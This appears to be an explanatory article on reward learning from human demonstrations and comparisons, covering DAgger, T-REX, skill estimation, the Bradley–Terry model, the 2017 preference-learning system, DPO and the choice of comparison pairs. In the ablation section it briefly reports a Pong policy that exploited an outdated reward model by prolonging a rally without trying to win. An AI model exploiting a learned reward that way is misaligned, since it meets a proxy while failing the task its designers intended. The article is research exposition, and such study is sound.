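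Other tasks need a skill that the person who wants the result lacks. A patient can tell whether a prosthetic hand grips a cup comfortably without being able to program or steer the grip. Nobody can demonstrate a result beyond human ability, such as an assembly sequence faster than any worker can manage.

Most people who can steer a robot will steer it imperfectly. Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, analysed recordings from an earlier experiment in which participants first specified what they wanted the robot to do. They drew traffic rules on the floor plan of a simulated warehouse, marking roads with a preferred direction and areas the robot must not enter. Each participant then steered the robot across the warehouse. In all six usable recordings, participants broke their own rules. Each drove against their chosen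 direction between 3 and 40 times, and one also entered the forbidden areas six times.

An imitator would copy these mistakes. Inverse reinforcement learning could do worse by treating them as evidence of what the demonstrator wants. If the demonstrator is assumed to be an expert, the method would infer that somebody who drove the wrong way 40 times had little objection to doing so.

### Drifting into situations nobody demonstrated

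Good demonstrations also cause problems, because they don't show how to recover from mistakes. A skilled driver stays in the middle of the lane, so the record contains no examples of what to do with two wheels on the verge. A learner that copies the driver will eventually drift a little to one side, where it has fewer examples to follow. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from the situations it has seen.

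Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how badly such errors can compound. Suppose a policy chooses wrongly in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the situations that the demonstrator met. Over a task of $T$ steps, that comes to $\varepsilon T$ slips on average. In the worst case a slip leaves the learner so lost that it gets everything wrong from then on, which is at most $T$ steps. Multiplying the two gives the bound:

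$$\text{extra mistakes} \le \varepsilon T \times T = \varepsilon T^2.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the learner makes one slip per attempt on average, and the bound is 100 mistakes, or one at every step of the task. If slips did not affect later steps, the bound would be 1. Doubling the length of the task doubles the expected slips but quadruples the bound.

This is a rather contrived worst case. To reach 100 mistakes, the learner has to make its one slip at the first step of every attempt and never recover. If slips are equally likely at every step but still permanent, the expected number of mistakes is about 37. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example from sequence prediction in which a later slip can undo an earlier one, and the formula it gives for this example yields about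 29. In a task where small errors correct themselves, the number may stay close to 1. Still, 29 mistakes in 100 steps is a lot for a policy that was 99% accurate in training, and a designer who tests it only on situations the demonstrator encountered will measure 99% accuracy.

### Asking for corrections where the learner goes wrong

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The learner practises, and the expert supplies the right answers for the situations it gets itself into:

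1. Collect demonstrations from the expert and train a policy to copy them.
2. Let that policy attempt the task, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action they would have taken in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on the whole collection, and return to step 2.

After several rounds, the data include the verge as well as the middle of the lane. Ross and colleagues proved that with enough rounds, one of the policies will exceed the expert's own cost by no more than roughly

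$$u\,\varepsilon\,T + \text{a constant}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the best error rate any policy of the chosen type could achieve on the situations collected over all the rounds, and $u$ is the most damage a single wrong action can do if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a step or so, $u$ is about 1, and the example above comes to about 1 mistake plus the constant. On a cliff road, the expert may be unable to recover from one wrong turn of the wheel, so $u$ can be as large as $T$, which brings back the old bound of $\varepsilon T^2$.

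DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart and at playing Super Mario Bros. A human supplied the answers for the racing game, but for Mario they came from a near-optimal planning program that could answer any number of questions. Answering is harder for people, who have to say how they would steer a car that does not respond to their steering, in situations they would never have got into. DAgger also requires more skill from the expert than an ordinary demonstration does, so it does not help with teaching the Hopper robot to backflip. Someone who cannot perform the backflip by controlling the robot's three motors cannot say what each motor should do when the robot is halfway to the floor.

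### Getting past poor demonstrations

A policy trained to match a mediocre demonstrator will be no better than mediocre. T-REX, a method published by Daniel Brown and colleagues in 2019, avoids this limit by also using a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best. It trains a reward model to give higher total reward to better-ranked demonstrations, then trains a policy to maximise that reward.

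Suppose three amateurs drive a lap in 90, 80 and 70 seconds, and somebody ranks the laps. If the better laps have faster corners and fewer swerves, the reward model can learn this from the ranking, and the policy can then corner faster than any of the three drivers. In tests on Atari video games, the demonstrations came from partly trained computer players. The resulting policies beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games, and more than doubled its score in some.

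Learning excellent performance from ranked poor attempts works only if the same qualities that separate bad from middling performance also separate middling from excellent. In a backflip, faster rotation may distinguish a decent attempt from a failed one, but beyond some point it makes Hopper land on its head. A ranking of poor flips does not show this. Ranking also requires a person to judge the attempts, which goes beyond demonstrating.

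Carreno-Medrano and colleagues ask for no ranking. They estimate the demonstrator's skill from the demonstration itself, at the same time as the goal. In simplified form, their model gives each action a probability

$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta\, Q(s,a)},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward that the person can expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\beta$ is the *rationality coefficient*, which measures how reliably the person's choices follow their own reward. (Carreno-Medrano and colleagues write the same quantity the other way up, so that a high number means low skill.) If one route is worth 5 and another 4, a person with $\beta = 3$ takes the better one 95% of the time. With $\beta = 0.3$ the figure is 57%, little better than tossing a coin. The learner starts with a list of possible goals and skill levels, works out how probable the observed behaviour would be under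 each combination, and shifts its belief towards the combinations that fit.

In 300 simulated cases, assuming the wrong skill level made the error in the resulting policy's value about 100 times larger than estimating both quantities together. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of joint estimation, because the researchers deliberately set the assumed skill far from the truth, for instance by treating experts as novices, and made sure the true answer was on the list of candidates. When they left it off, the error grew about sixfold.

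The warehouse recordings are a harder test. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues inferred each participant's goal and computed how a highly skilled driver with that goal would have driven. All six routes became shorter. One participant had gone the wrong way 40 times, and the new route never did, which looks like a success. For two others, the count rose from 3 to 5 and from 23 to 37. The goal that best fit their driving gave no weight to the roads, even though they had drawn those roads themselves. They may have changed their minds while driving, or they may have been worse drivers than the model could account for.

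A single recording cannot separate what a person wants from what they are able to do, because both affect the recorded behavior. Another participant's driving could have come from a skilled driver who did not care about the roads or an unskilled driver who did not care about the forbidden areas. More recordings of the same person would help, since a skilled driver repeats the same choice, while an unskilled one tends to make mistakes in different places. In the simulations, the resulting policies came close to the ideal after about ten demonstrations.

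A more recent approach needs so few demonstrations that someone can take the time to make them good. In *TREND*, Huang, Levy and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robot arms with one expert demonstration for pressing a button, two for opening a drawer and three for using a hammer. The policy first copied these, then kept copying them while it learned from comparisons. Even when the researchers reversed 40% of the comparisons at random, it succeeded about 80% of the time. Other methods that received the same demonstrations but handled the wrong comparisons less well had success rates nearly 40 percentage points lower on the button and 70 lower on the hammer. A few demonstrations can therefore help a lot as a starting point, but they were not enough on their own, and they had to come from an expert. The errors in these tests were in the comparisons, and a program produced them.

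### Do people want a car to drive as they do?

Corrections and estimates of skill both assume that a person's best performance is what they want from the machine. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this assumption with 15 students in a driving simulator. In the first session, each student drove 9.6 miles of motorway and city streets. In the second, they rode as passengers while the simulated car drove parts of the same route in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another student's and their own.

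The researchers did not tell the passengers that one of the styles was their own. To hide this, they changed the scenery, reordered the tasks and smoothed out jerks in the steering, because people in a pilot study had recognised their own clumsy braking. After each task, the passengers rated every style on a seven-point scale for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. Basu and colleagues separately computed how defensive each style was from measurements such as the distance to the car in front and the speed through a turn.

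Nine of the 15 people preferred a style other than their own on at least one of the four tasks. On average, people preferred a significantly more defensive style than the one they had driven in. On each task, 46% to 67% misidentified the style closest to their own, and 80% to 93% preferred the style they believed was closest. The defensiveness of the style they preferred correlated strongly (0.86) with the defensiveness of the style they thought was theirs, which correlated only weakly (0.40) with the defensiveness of their actual style. One passenger complained about a recording of their own driving, saying that the car had left "more than I would have probably" in front of it.

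A learner watching these people drive would have learned the wrong style, even though the demonstrations were skilled and honest. Estimating the drivers' skill would not have helped, because the model represents departures from the goal as random errors. A driver who always follows closely therefore looks like an expert who enjoys following closely. It is also unclear how well people could demonstrate the style they would like as passengers if asked to, since many of them could not recognise the style they already had.

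The study is small, and the size of the gap is uncertain. The simulator did not move, which may have dulled the passengers' sense of speed. They chose from only four styles, so the one they rated highest was not necessarily the one they would have liked best. The preference also varied with the task. Only two of the four tasks showed a significant difference when analyzed separately. On a third, several participants had driven more cautiously than even the defensive car, and the average preference was for a more aggressive style than their own. No simple rule, such as copying the driver and adding a margin of caution, would fit all four tasks.

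Yet the passengers easily formed a preference once they were in the car. Palan and colleagues cite the study as a reason to let people choose between behaviours the robot performs, because people then judge the behaviour as they will experience it.

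## How does a learner turn comparisons into a reward?

When a passenger picks one driving style over another, the learner gets a single choice, but reinforcement learning requires a numerical reward for each step the car takes. Most methods therefore assume that each option has a hidden value to the person, who usually but not always picks the option with the higher value. The learner then looks for the values that make the person's actual choices most likely.

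### The Bradley–Terry model

In 1927, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone built a theory of measurement on the assumption that the impression an object makes varies a little from moment to moment. Someone who lifts two nearly equal weights would therefore sometimes call the lighter one heavier, but less often as the difference grows. This makes inconsistent answers useful for estimating the size of a difference. If people prefer clip A to clip B 95 times in 100, but clip C to clip D only 55 times in 100, then A and B are probably further apart in value than C and D.

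The formula that most researchers now use carries the names of Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already documented it in 1928, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023). Each item has a positive strength, and its chance of winning a comparison is its share of the pair's combined strength. An item with strength 3 therefore beats an item with strength 1 three times in four. If we write each strength as $e^R$, where $R$ can be any number, the probability that a person prefers A to B is

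$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}.$$

Carreno-Medrano and colleagues applied the same rule to a demonstrator's actions, and here it has two options and a rationality coefficient of 1. Thurstone's model assumes that the differences follow a bell curve, while Bradley and Terry's assumes a logistic curve, which is easier to compute. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) notes that the two models give nearly identical estimates.

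To apply the formula to clips, a reward model $\hat r$ predicts a reward for every step, and the value of a segment is the sum of these predictions:

$$R_i = \sum_t \hat r(s^i_t, a^i_t).$$

Suppose the reward model gives one clip of Hopper a sum of 2.0 and another a sum of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the model predicts that a person will prefer the first clip with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1.5})$, or about 0.82. The person then answers, and a quantity called the *cross-entropy loss* measures how badly the prediction did:

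$$L = -\big[\,y \ln P + (1 - y)\ln(1 - P)\,\big].$$

$P$ is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip, and $y$ is 1 if they preferred the first, 0 if they preferred the second, and one half if they called the clips equally good. The loss is $-\ln 0.82$, or 0.20, if the person agrees with the prediction, and $-\ln 0.18$, or 1.70, if they pick the other clip.

Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the total loss over all the answers. An answer that agrees with the model pushes the two sums apart with a force of 0.18, and an answer that contradicts it pushes them together with a force of 0.82, so surprising answers change the model more. The push applies to every step in both clips. If both clips begin with the same crouch, one clip raises the crouch's predicted reward and the other lowers it equally, so the changes cancel. If Hopper then rotates in the preferred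 clip and topples over in the other, the predicted reward rises for rotating and falls for toppling. Many judgements of whole clips can therefore produce a reward for single steps.

The formula uses only the difference between the sums. Adding 100 to both sums gives 102.0 and 100.5, and the predicted probability is still 0.82. Comparisons therefore cannot determine where zero lies on the reward scale. This is harmless if every attempt lasts equally long, because every attempt then gains the same total. But if an attempt ended whenever Hopper fell, adding a large positive constant to the reward at every step would encourage the robot to stay up, and a large negative one would encourage it to fall quickly.

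### Answers that do not fit the formula

People also click the wrong button. Under the plain formula, a person should prefer the other clip to one that is 10 points ahead only about once in 22,000 comparisons, so a single mistaken click produces a loss of 10 and can distort the reward model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the 2017 paper that describes the backflip, therefore assumes that 10% of answers are random. The prediction in the example becomes 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.79. All predictions now stay between 0.05 and 0.95, so the same mistake produces a loss of only about 3.

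Random slips are fairly easy to allow for, but the formula also makes the stricter assumption that odds multiply. If people prefer A to B by two to one and B to C by three to one, they must prefer A to C by six to one. Real answers need not follow this rule. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that when answers break it, the target of training is the closest set of probabilities that the formula can express. "Closest" refers to a standard measure of the distance between probabilities, averaged over the pairs in the data, so the pairs that people compare most often count most.

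In simulations by Pukdee and colleagues, collecting more comparisons did not remove the error that arises when choices do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. With 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the simulated choices followed the model and 6.6 points when they did not. The researchers also point out that the model may not fit when someone makes the better answer in each pair by editing the worse one, because the two answers then depend on each other.

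### Early experiments with robots and patients

Comparisons entered reinforcement learning around 2011. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag designed the method in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011) with swarms of small robots in mind. A swarm's goal applies to the whole group, so it is unclear what reward each robot should get, and a person can hardly demonstrate one robot's part. An expert can still watch two attempts and say which was better.

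Their robot performs, and the expert ranks the performance against earlier ones. An algorithm turns the rankings into a scoring formula, which the robot uses to screen new policies before showing the expert another. The score is a weighted sum of the share of time the robot spends in each kind of situation that its sensors can distinguish. The algorithm looks for small weights $w$ that put every preferred performance at least one point ahead:

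$$w \cdot u_{\text{better}} \ge w \cdot u_{\text{worse}} + 1 - \xi.$$

Here $u$ lists the shares of time and $\xi$ is a shortfall that the algorithm tries to keep small. The method uses no probabilities, and a pair already more than a point apart has no further effect. Situations the robot has never met have a weight of zero, so the score alone does not reward looking for them. The researchers therefore added a bonus for policies that differ from earlier ones.

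In a simulated maze, the robot reached the far end after showing the expert 39 policies on average. Without the learned score to filter out unpromising policies, it took 140. When two robots had to explore an arena together, learning the score made the search about ten times faster.

Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012), objected to arbitrary numerical rewards, such as the −60 that an earlier study of cancer treatment had assigned to a patient's death. In robot football, a corner is worth less than a goal and more than a throw-in, but it is hard to say by how much. Chess players already record such judgements with symbols. They mark moves on a scale from "??" for a blunder to "!!" for an excellent move, and use other symbols to show who is ahead. The symbol for "White has the upper hand" clearly describes a better position for White than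 the symbol for equality, but it does not indicate what share of such games White wins.

Fürnkranz and colleagues also allowed for pairs that cannot be ranked, such as two cancer treatments where one shrinks the tumour more and the other is less toxic. Their learner ranks the available actions in each situation without giving them numerical values. A 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues distinguishes this kind of approach from methods that fit a policy directly to the preferences and methods that estimate a numerical value for each option. Estimating numbers has a practical advantage because existing reinforcement learning algorithms can often maximise them.

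Akrour's expert had to judge a robot's whole performance. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli asked the expert to compare two short clips, usually ten steps long, that started from the same situation. They assumed that the expert has a target policy in mind and tends to prefer whichever clip is closer to what that policy would have done. By 2016, researchers had developed most of the later method. In *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann estimated a reward from the preferences, improved the policy, collected ten new trajectories, asked for one new preference and repeated the cycle. Their method did not need a model of how the environment responds to actions.

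These experiments left open whether the methods would work with human answers, because a program gave the answers in the tests by Akrour, Wilson and Wirth. Its answers were based on what the task required, and boredom could not affect them. The tasks were also small, such as getting an underpowered car up a hill.

### The 2017 system

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Paul Christiano and five colleagues, used real people and much harder tasks. It also replaced hand-picked features with neural networks, which learn from examples what to pay attention to. Three processes run at the same time:

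1. The policy acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. A program selects pairs of clips from the policy's behaviour and sends them to a person to compare.
3. The reward model trains on all the answers collected so far, using the Bradley–Terry loss. Pairs that the person could not compare are left out.

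The processes are asynchronous, so none of them waits for the others to finish. The policy keeps practising while the person is thinking, and the updated reward model takes effect as soon as it is ready. Because the reward changes while the policy is learning to maximise it, the researchers chose reinforcement learning algorithms that cope well with such changes. They asked questions most often at the start, then gradually less often. By the time the policy had practised twice as long, the rate of questions had roughly halved.

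The comparisons came from contractors who had read one or two sentences about each task. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer. Each experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of the learner's behaviour.

The researchers chose tasks that already had a reward function, hid it from the learner, and used it only to measure the learner's success. To remove other clues, they no longer ended attempts when a robot fell over, since the ending would have revealed part of the goal, and they covered the score in video games with a black rectangle. For comparison, they ran the same experiments with simulated answers that always favoured the clip with the higher true reward.

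On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human answers were enough to do nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward, although results varied more from run to run. Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful. But human answers worked better than simulated ones for teaching a four-legged robot called Ant to move. People had been told to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, and this helped more than the true reward's bonus for staying upright. With 1,400 simulated answers, the learner did slightly better on average than with the true reward. The researchers suggest that the reward model had learned to reward behaviour that usually leads to success, which designers try to do by hand when they shape a reward.

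Seven Atari games were harder, and people gave 5,500 answers for each. With simulated answers, the learner matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on *BeamRider* and *Pong*, and eventually did so on *Seaquest* and *Qbert*. On *Space Invaders* and *Breakout* it improved substantially but never matched ordinary reinforcement learning. Human answers usually worked as well as the same number of simulated answers or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated answers. Christiano and colleagues suspected that human answers did worse because people made mistakes, contractors working on the same run disagreed, and the uneven pace of work concentrated answers on a few stages of learning.

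The learner never got past the first level of *Qbert* with human answers, probably because short clips of the game are confusing and hard to judge. In *Enduro*, a racing game, the learner did better with human answers than with the true reward. A learner that drives at random rarely overtakes anyone, so it seldom earns points, but people tended to reward any progress towards the cars ahead.

The researchers tested the method on three goals that have no reward function, which is the kind it was meant for. The Hopper robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat it after 900 answers, which took under four seconds each on average. A two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg after 800 answers. In *Enduro*, a car learned to keep level with other cars after about 1,300 answers, although changes in the background disrupted this. The researchers gave these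 answers themselves, so the Hopper result does not show how well a newcomer could teach a backflip.

Short clips made collecting comparisons affordable. The 2017 team collected about 100 times as many comparisons as Akrour's later experiments, in which people judged whole performances, but used less than ten times as much human time. An Atari experiment cost about $25 in computing and about $36 in labour for 5,000 answers at the US minimum wage. At those prices, the researchers saw little to gain from reducing the number of questions further.

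### Which parts of the system mattered

The researchers then changed one part of the system at a time. These tests, known as ablations, show how much each part contributed.

One ablation replaced comparisons with scores. The reward model received each clip's true total reward and learned to predict it by minimising the squared error. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the rewards varied widely in size. If one clip is worth 1,000 and two others are worth 10 and 12, most of the squared error comes from the 1,000, and the model may never learn to distinguish the 10 from the 12. With comparisons, a difference of 988 has little more effect than a difference of 10, because both make the preference almost certain.

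On Atari games, the researchers had already reduced each reward to roughly its sign, so this problem did not arise. Comparisons and scores gave quite different results on individual games, but neither was better overall.

The scores in this test came from a program and were perfectly accurate, so the test shows that comparisons can be easier for a reward model to learn from even when the scores contain no human error. It cannot show that people compare more reliably than they score. The researchers used comparisons mainly because they found them much easier to give consistently, especially for robots, but they reported this as an impression and did not measure it.

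In another ablation, run only on the robotics tasks, the stand-in for human judges saw single frames instead of clips. The learner did much worse with the same number of answers. A single frame of Hopper in mid-air does not show whether it is rotating or falling. Longer clips were more helpful per answer but less helpful per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. With longer clips, the time they needed grew in proportion to the length, so the researchers used the shortest clips in that range.

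Collecting all the answers before the policy has learned much can fail, because the reward model is then trained only on clumsy early behaviour, which the policy soon moves beyond. In *Pong*, a policy trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it kept up the same rally endlessly. If people keep answering during training, they can see this behaviour and judge it worse than the alternatives. This resembles DAgger, in which an expert gives the right action for situations that the learner gets itself into, but here people only have to recognise the better of two clips.

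### Direct preference optimisation

For language models, a popular method called direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, set out its derivation. The policy here is the language model itself, which gives each possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. The usual aim is to increase the reward without moving too far from the starting model $\pi_0$, so the training objective subtracts a penalty for the distance, with a weight $\lambda$. The policy that does best under this objective has a known form:

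$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)}, \quad\text{so}\quad r(x,y) = \lambda \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \lambda \ln Z(x).$$

The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is hard to compute, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from another's, just as the added 100 did for the clips. We can then put the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and training has made answer A three times as probable as it was at the start and answer B half as probable. The implied difference in reward is $\ln(3/0.5)$, or 1.79, which gives an 86% chance that a person prefers A. DPO compares this prediction with the person's choice, computes the same loss as before and adjusts the language model directly. It therefore needs neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement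 learning stage, but it still relies on the same assumption about how people choose.

### Choosing which pairs to show

Some questions are more useful than others, whichever method uses the answers. There is little point in asking whether a finished backflip is better than a fall, since the reward model can already predict the answer. The 2017 system trained three reward models on different random samples of the answers and averaged their predictions. To choose questions, it drew ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as it needed, had each model predict which clip a person would prefer, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

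If the three models give the first clip a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of being preferred, the pair is a good one to show the person, because either answer will show that at least one model is badly wrong. If all three give it a 50% chance, the pair will not be selected. The person's answer is just as hard to predict, but all three models rate the clips as about equally good.

On some tasks, this method did worse than picking pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues called disagreement a "crude approximation" to the value of a question and did not investigate further. One plausible reason is that, with only three models, disagreement may be partly chance. The models' predictions may also differ most on clips that people find hard to judge, or on strange clips that a good policy will rarely produce, whereas random selection covers the policy's ordinary behaviour.

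A more principled approach is to estimate how much an answer would change the learner's beliefs. Suppose eight reward functions are equally plausible and the person never makes a mistake. If four give a higher reward to one clip and four to the other, either answer rules out four. If seven give a higher reward to the same clip, the answer will probably rule out only one, and the average number ruled out is 1.75. Wilson and colleagues adapted this approach to uncertain answers. For each candidate pair, their program calculates how far its beliefs would shift after either answer and weights the two shifts by how likely each answer is.

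On the task of driving a car up a hill, 50 questions chosen this way did as well as more than 500 random ones. The random pairs often looked almost identical, because many different policies produce nearly the same behaviour. The method also helped a lot with balancing a pole on a cart. It made little difference on two other tasks, including a swinging two-part robot for which 25 random questions were already enough. Estimating the change in beliefs was slightly better on three of the four tasks than a simpler method based on disagreement, but it took about ten times as much computing.

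A learner may not need to know the person's whole reward function, however. It needs to find a good policy. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, therefore chose the next performance $u$ to show by its *expected utility of selection*:

$$\text{EUS}(u) = \mathbb{E}_w\big[\max(w \cdot u,\; w \cdot u_{\text{best}})\big].$$

Here $u_{\text{best}}$ is the best performance so far, and the average runs over all the weights $w$ that fit the person's earlier answers. Suppose the best performance so far is certainly worth 5. A cautious new policy is certainly worth 6, while a bold one is equally likely to be worth 9 or 1. The bold policy is worth 5 on average, but if it turns out badly, the learner can keep the old one, worth 5. Its expected utility of selection is therefore (9 + 5)/2 = 7, compared with 6 for the cautious policy. The learner therefore shows the bold one.

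The exact calculation is too slow for realistic problems, so APRIL approximates it. On the hill-climbing task and a simulated cancer treatment, APRIL needed about 15 comparisons to catch up with an inverse reinforcement learning method that had started from an expert's demonstration. The answers again came from a program, which made no mistakes.

### Choosing pairs for language models

For language models, by contrast, generating another answer costs little, while having a person carefully compare two answers can be expensive. Han and colleagues therefore propose generating many answers to each prompt and asking people to compare only the most informative pairs. They choose all the pairs in advance because companies often send comparisons to annotators in large batches.

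Their analysis starts from the fact that some errors matter more than others. A language model trained with DPO on $n$ comparisons will fall short of the best possible policy by at most roughly

$$\frac{C}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big),$$

provided that $n$ is large enough and several technical assumptions hold. The matrix $\Sigma_D$ describes how much the chosen pairs reveal about each direction in which the model could change, and the dagger denotes a kind of inverse. The matrix $I$ describes how much the model's behaviour changes with a step in each direction, $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries, and $C$ is a constant. Han and colleagues also proved a lower bound of the same form, so no other way of learning from the same pairs can do much better on average.

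In a simple case, there are two directions, errors in the first matter four times as much as errors in the second, and each comparison gives information about only one of them. If a fraction $p$ of the comparisons goes to the first direction, the quantity to minimise is $4/p + 1/(1-p)$. An even split gives 8 + 2 = 10. Giving two thirds of the comparisons to the first direction gives 6 + 3 = 9, so an even split would need about 11% more comparisons to do as well. In practice, the ideal choice depends on the preferences the learner is trying to discover. Han and colleagues use the starting model as a substitute, and show that this works well if training does not move the model too far.

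In simulations with 200 prompts and 16 answers to each, this method of selecting comparisons reduced the shortfall by 4% to 44% compared with one earlier method and by about 60% compared with another. Comparing the answers that the starting model was most likely to give worked poorly. The method also improved two small language models. One learned to write positive film reviews from only 175 comparisons. The other learned from 50% or 60% of a set of 160,800 comparisons of chatbot answers, and GPT-4.1 judged its answers better more often than those of a model trained on an arbitrary selection of the same size. These language-model tests compared the method only with arbitrary selection, and both models are much smaller than current commercial ones.

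Pukdee and colleagues studied a related property, *connectivity*. If people compare A with B and B with C, the learner can infer something about A and C without asking. If the comparisons fall into separate clusters, the learner cannot infer how items in different clusters compare, however many comparisons each cluster contains. In their simulations, choosing pairs that were all very easy or all very hard reduced connectivity, and accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low. Accuracy could also be poor when connectivity was high, because the differences in value between items could still be too small to learn.

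The researchers then trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on general requests from one of the four, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback did best, predicting 82% of preferences correctly. The models trained on the two datasets that emphasise safety reached 74% and 75%. The model trained on the fourth dataset, SHP, reached 78%. SHP produced smaller differences in predicted reward than the safety datasets but was far better connected to the test questions. Another reward model supplied the correct answers for this test, so the percentages measure agreement with that model and not directly with people.

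## Are comparisons really more reliable than scores?

The 2017 team chose comparisons because people seemed to give them more consistently than scores, but it never measured this. A simple argument suggests that comparisons should have no advantage. Two scores already contain a comparison, plus the size of the gap. In information theory, the *data processing inequality* is the rule that no calculation on data can add information to it. So if a comparison is just two scores with the size of the gap removed, a learner cannot learn anything from it that it couldn't learn from the scores.

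The argument assumes that a person comparing two clips first scores each one mentally and then reports which score was higher. If the person instead judges the difference directly, the comparison has its own errors, which may be smaller than the errors in scores. The experiments on tones gave some reason to think that people judge differences directly.

Suppose clip A is really one point better than clip B, and a person's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The errors in the two scores combine, so the gap between them has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2^2 + 2^2}$, or 2.83. Suppose also that the same person, looking at both clips together, perceives the difference with an error of only 1. If $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a value from a bell curve falls less than $x$ standard deviations above the average, then

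$$P(\text{scores in the right order}) = \Phi(1/2.83) = 0.64, \qquad P(\text{comparison right}) = \Phi(1/1) = 0.84.$$

To match that single comparison, the person would have to score each clip eight times, with independent errors, and average the results. If people compared clips by scoring each one in their heads, their comparisons would also be right only 64% of the time. These error sizes are made up, and only experiments can show whether people make smaller errors when they compare.

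### Seven tasks, each done in two ways

Shah and colleagues tested this in 2014 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They gave each of seven tasks to 100 workers and paid them 20 cents each. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to give numbers or make comparisons. In one task, some workers estimated the ages of ten people from photographs, while others saw the photographs in pairs and said who was older. Five of the tasks had correct answers. The other two, about advertising taglines and image search results, did not, so the researchers counted how often workers contradicted one another.

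To treat both groups alike, the researchers turned the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive scores was higher. A tie counted as half an error. In the 2014 results, comparisons had a lower error rate than scores in all seven tasks. The largest gap was for distances between American cities, where the error rate was 17% for comparisons and 46% for scores.

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) revised several of these figures in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, and the table uses the revised versions. The error rate for city distances estimated as numbers is now 20% instead of 46%, and scores do slightly better than comparisons for taglines.

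| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Seconds per comparison | Seconds per score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | – | – |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 10.5 | 9.0 |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 42% | 79 | 66 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 13.2 | 13.4 |
| Quality of taglines | 44% | 42% | 50 | 34 |
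| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 10.5 | 9.3 |

Comparisons still do better in six of the seven, but mostly by a few percentage points. A rough calculation from the published standard deviations suggests that only the gaps for circles and piano notes are clearly larger than chance would produce. These results support comparisons much less strongly than the 2014 figures did.

Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, used data from six of the tasks to test the assumption behind the original puzzle, that people compare items by privately scoring them. If they do, each item should win as often in direct comparisons as in comparisons worked out from scores. Across the six tasks combined, the win rates differed, and a difference this large would turn up only about three times in a thousand if the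 true rates were the same. When the tasks were tested separately, only the age task showed a statistically significant difference. The test does not show which kind of answer is more accurate.

### How many answers did each version require?

Shah and colleagues also reported that workers took less time to compare city distances (84 seconds) than to estimate them (144 seconds). But the workers who compared seem to have answered half as many questions. Those who estimated gave 16 distances each. For this task, Rastogi and colleagues list 408 direct comparisons and 392 worked out from scores, a total of 800 from 100 workers, or eight each. So each worker who compared saw the same 16 distances in eight pairs.

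The last two columns of the table apply the same calculation to every task in Rastogi's data, dividing the median time by the number of answers required. A comparison took longer than a score in four of the six tasks and was only slightly quicker in the other two. Workers still got through the same set of items sooner by comparing in every task, because each comparison covers two items. Whether this saves a designer anything depends on how much can be learned from eight comparisons relative to sixteen scores.

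### When does lower noise outweigh the single bit?

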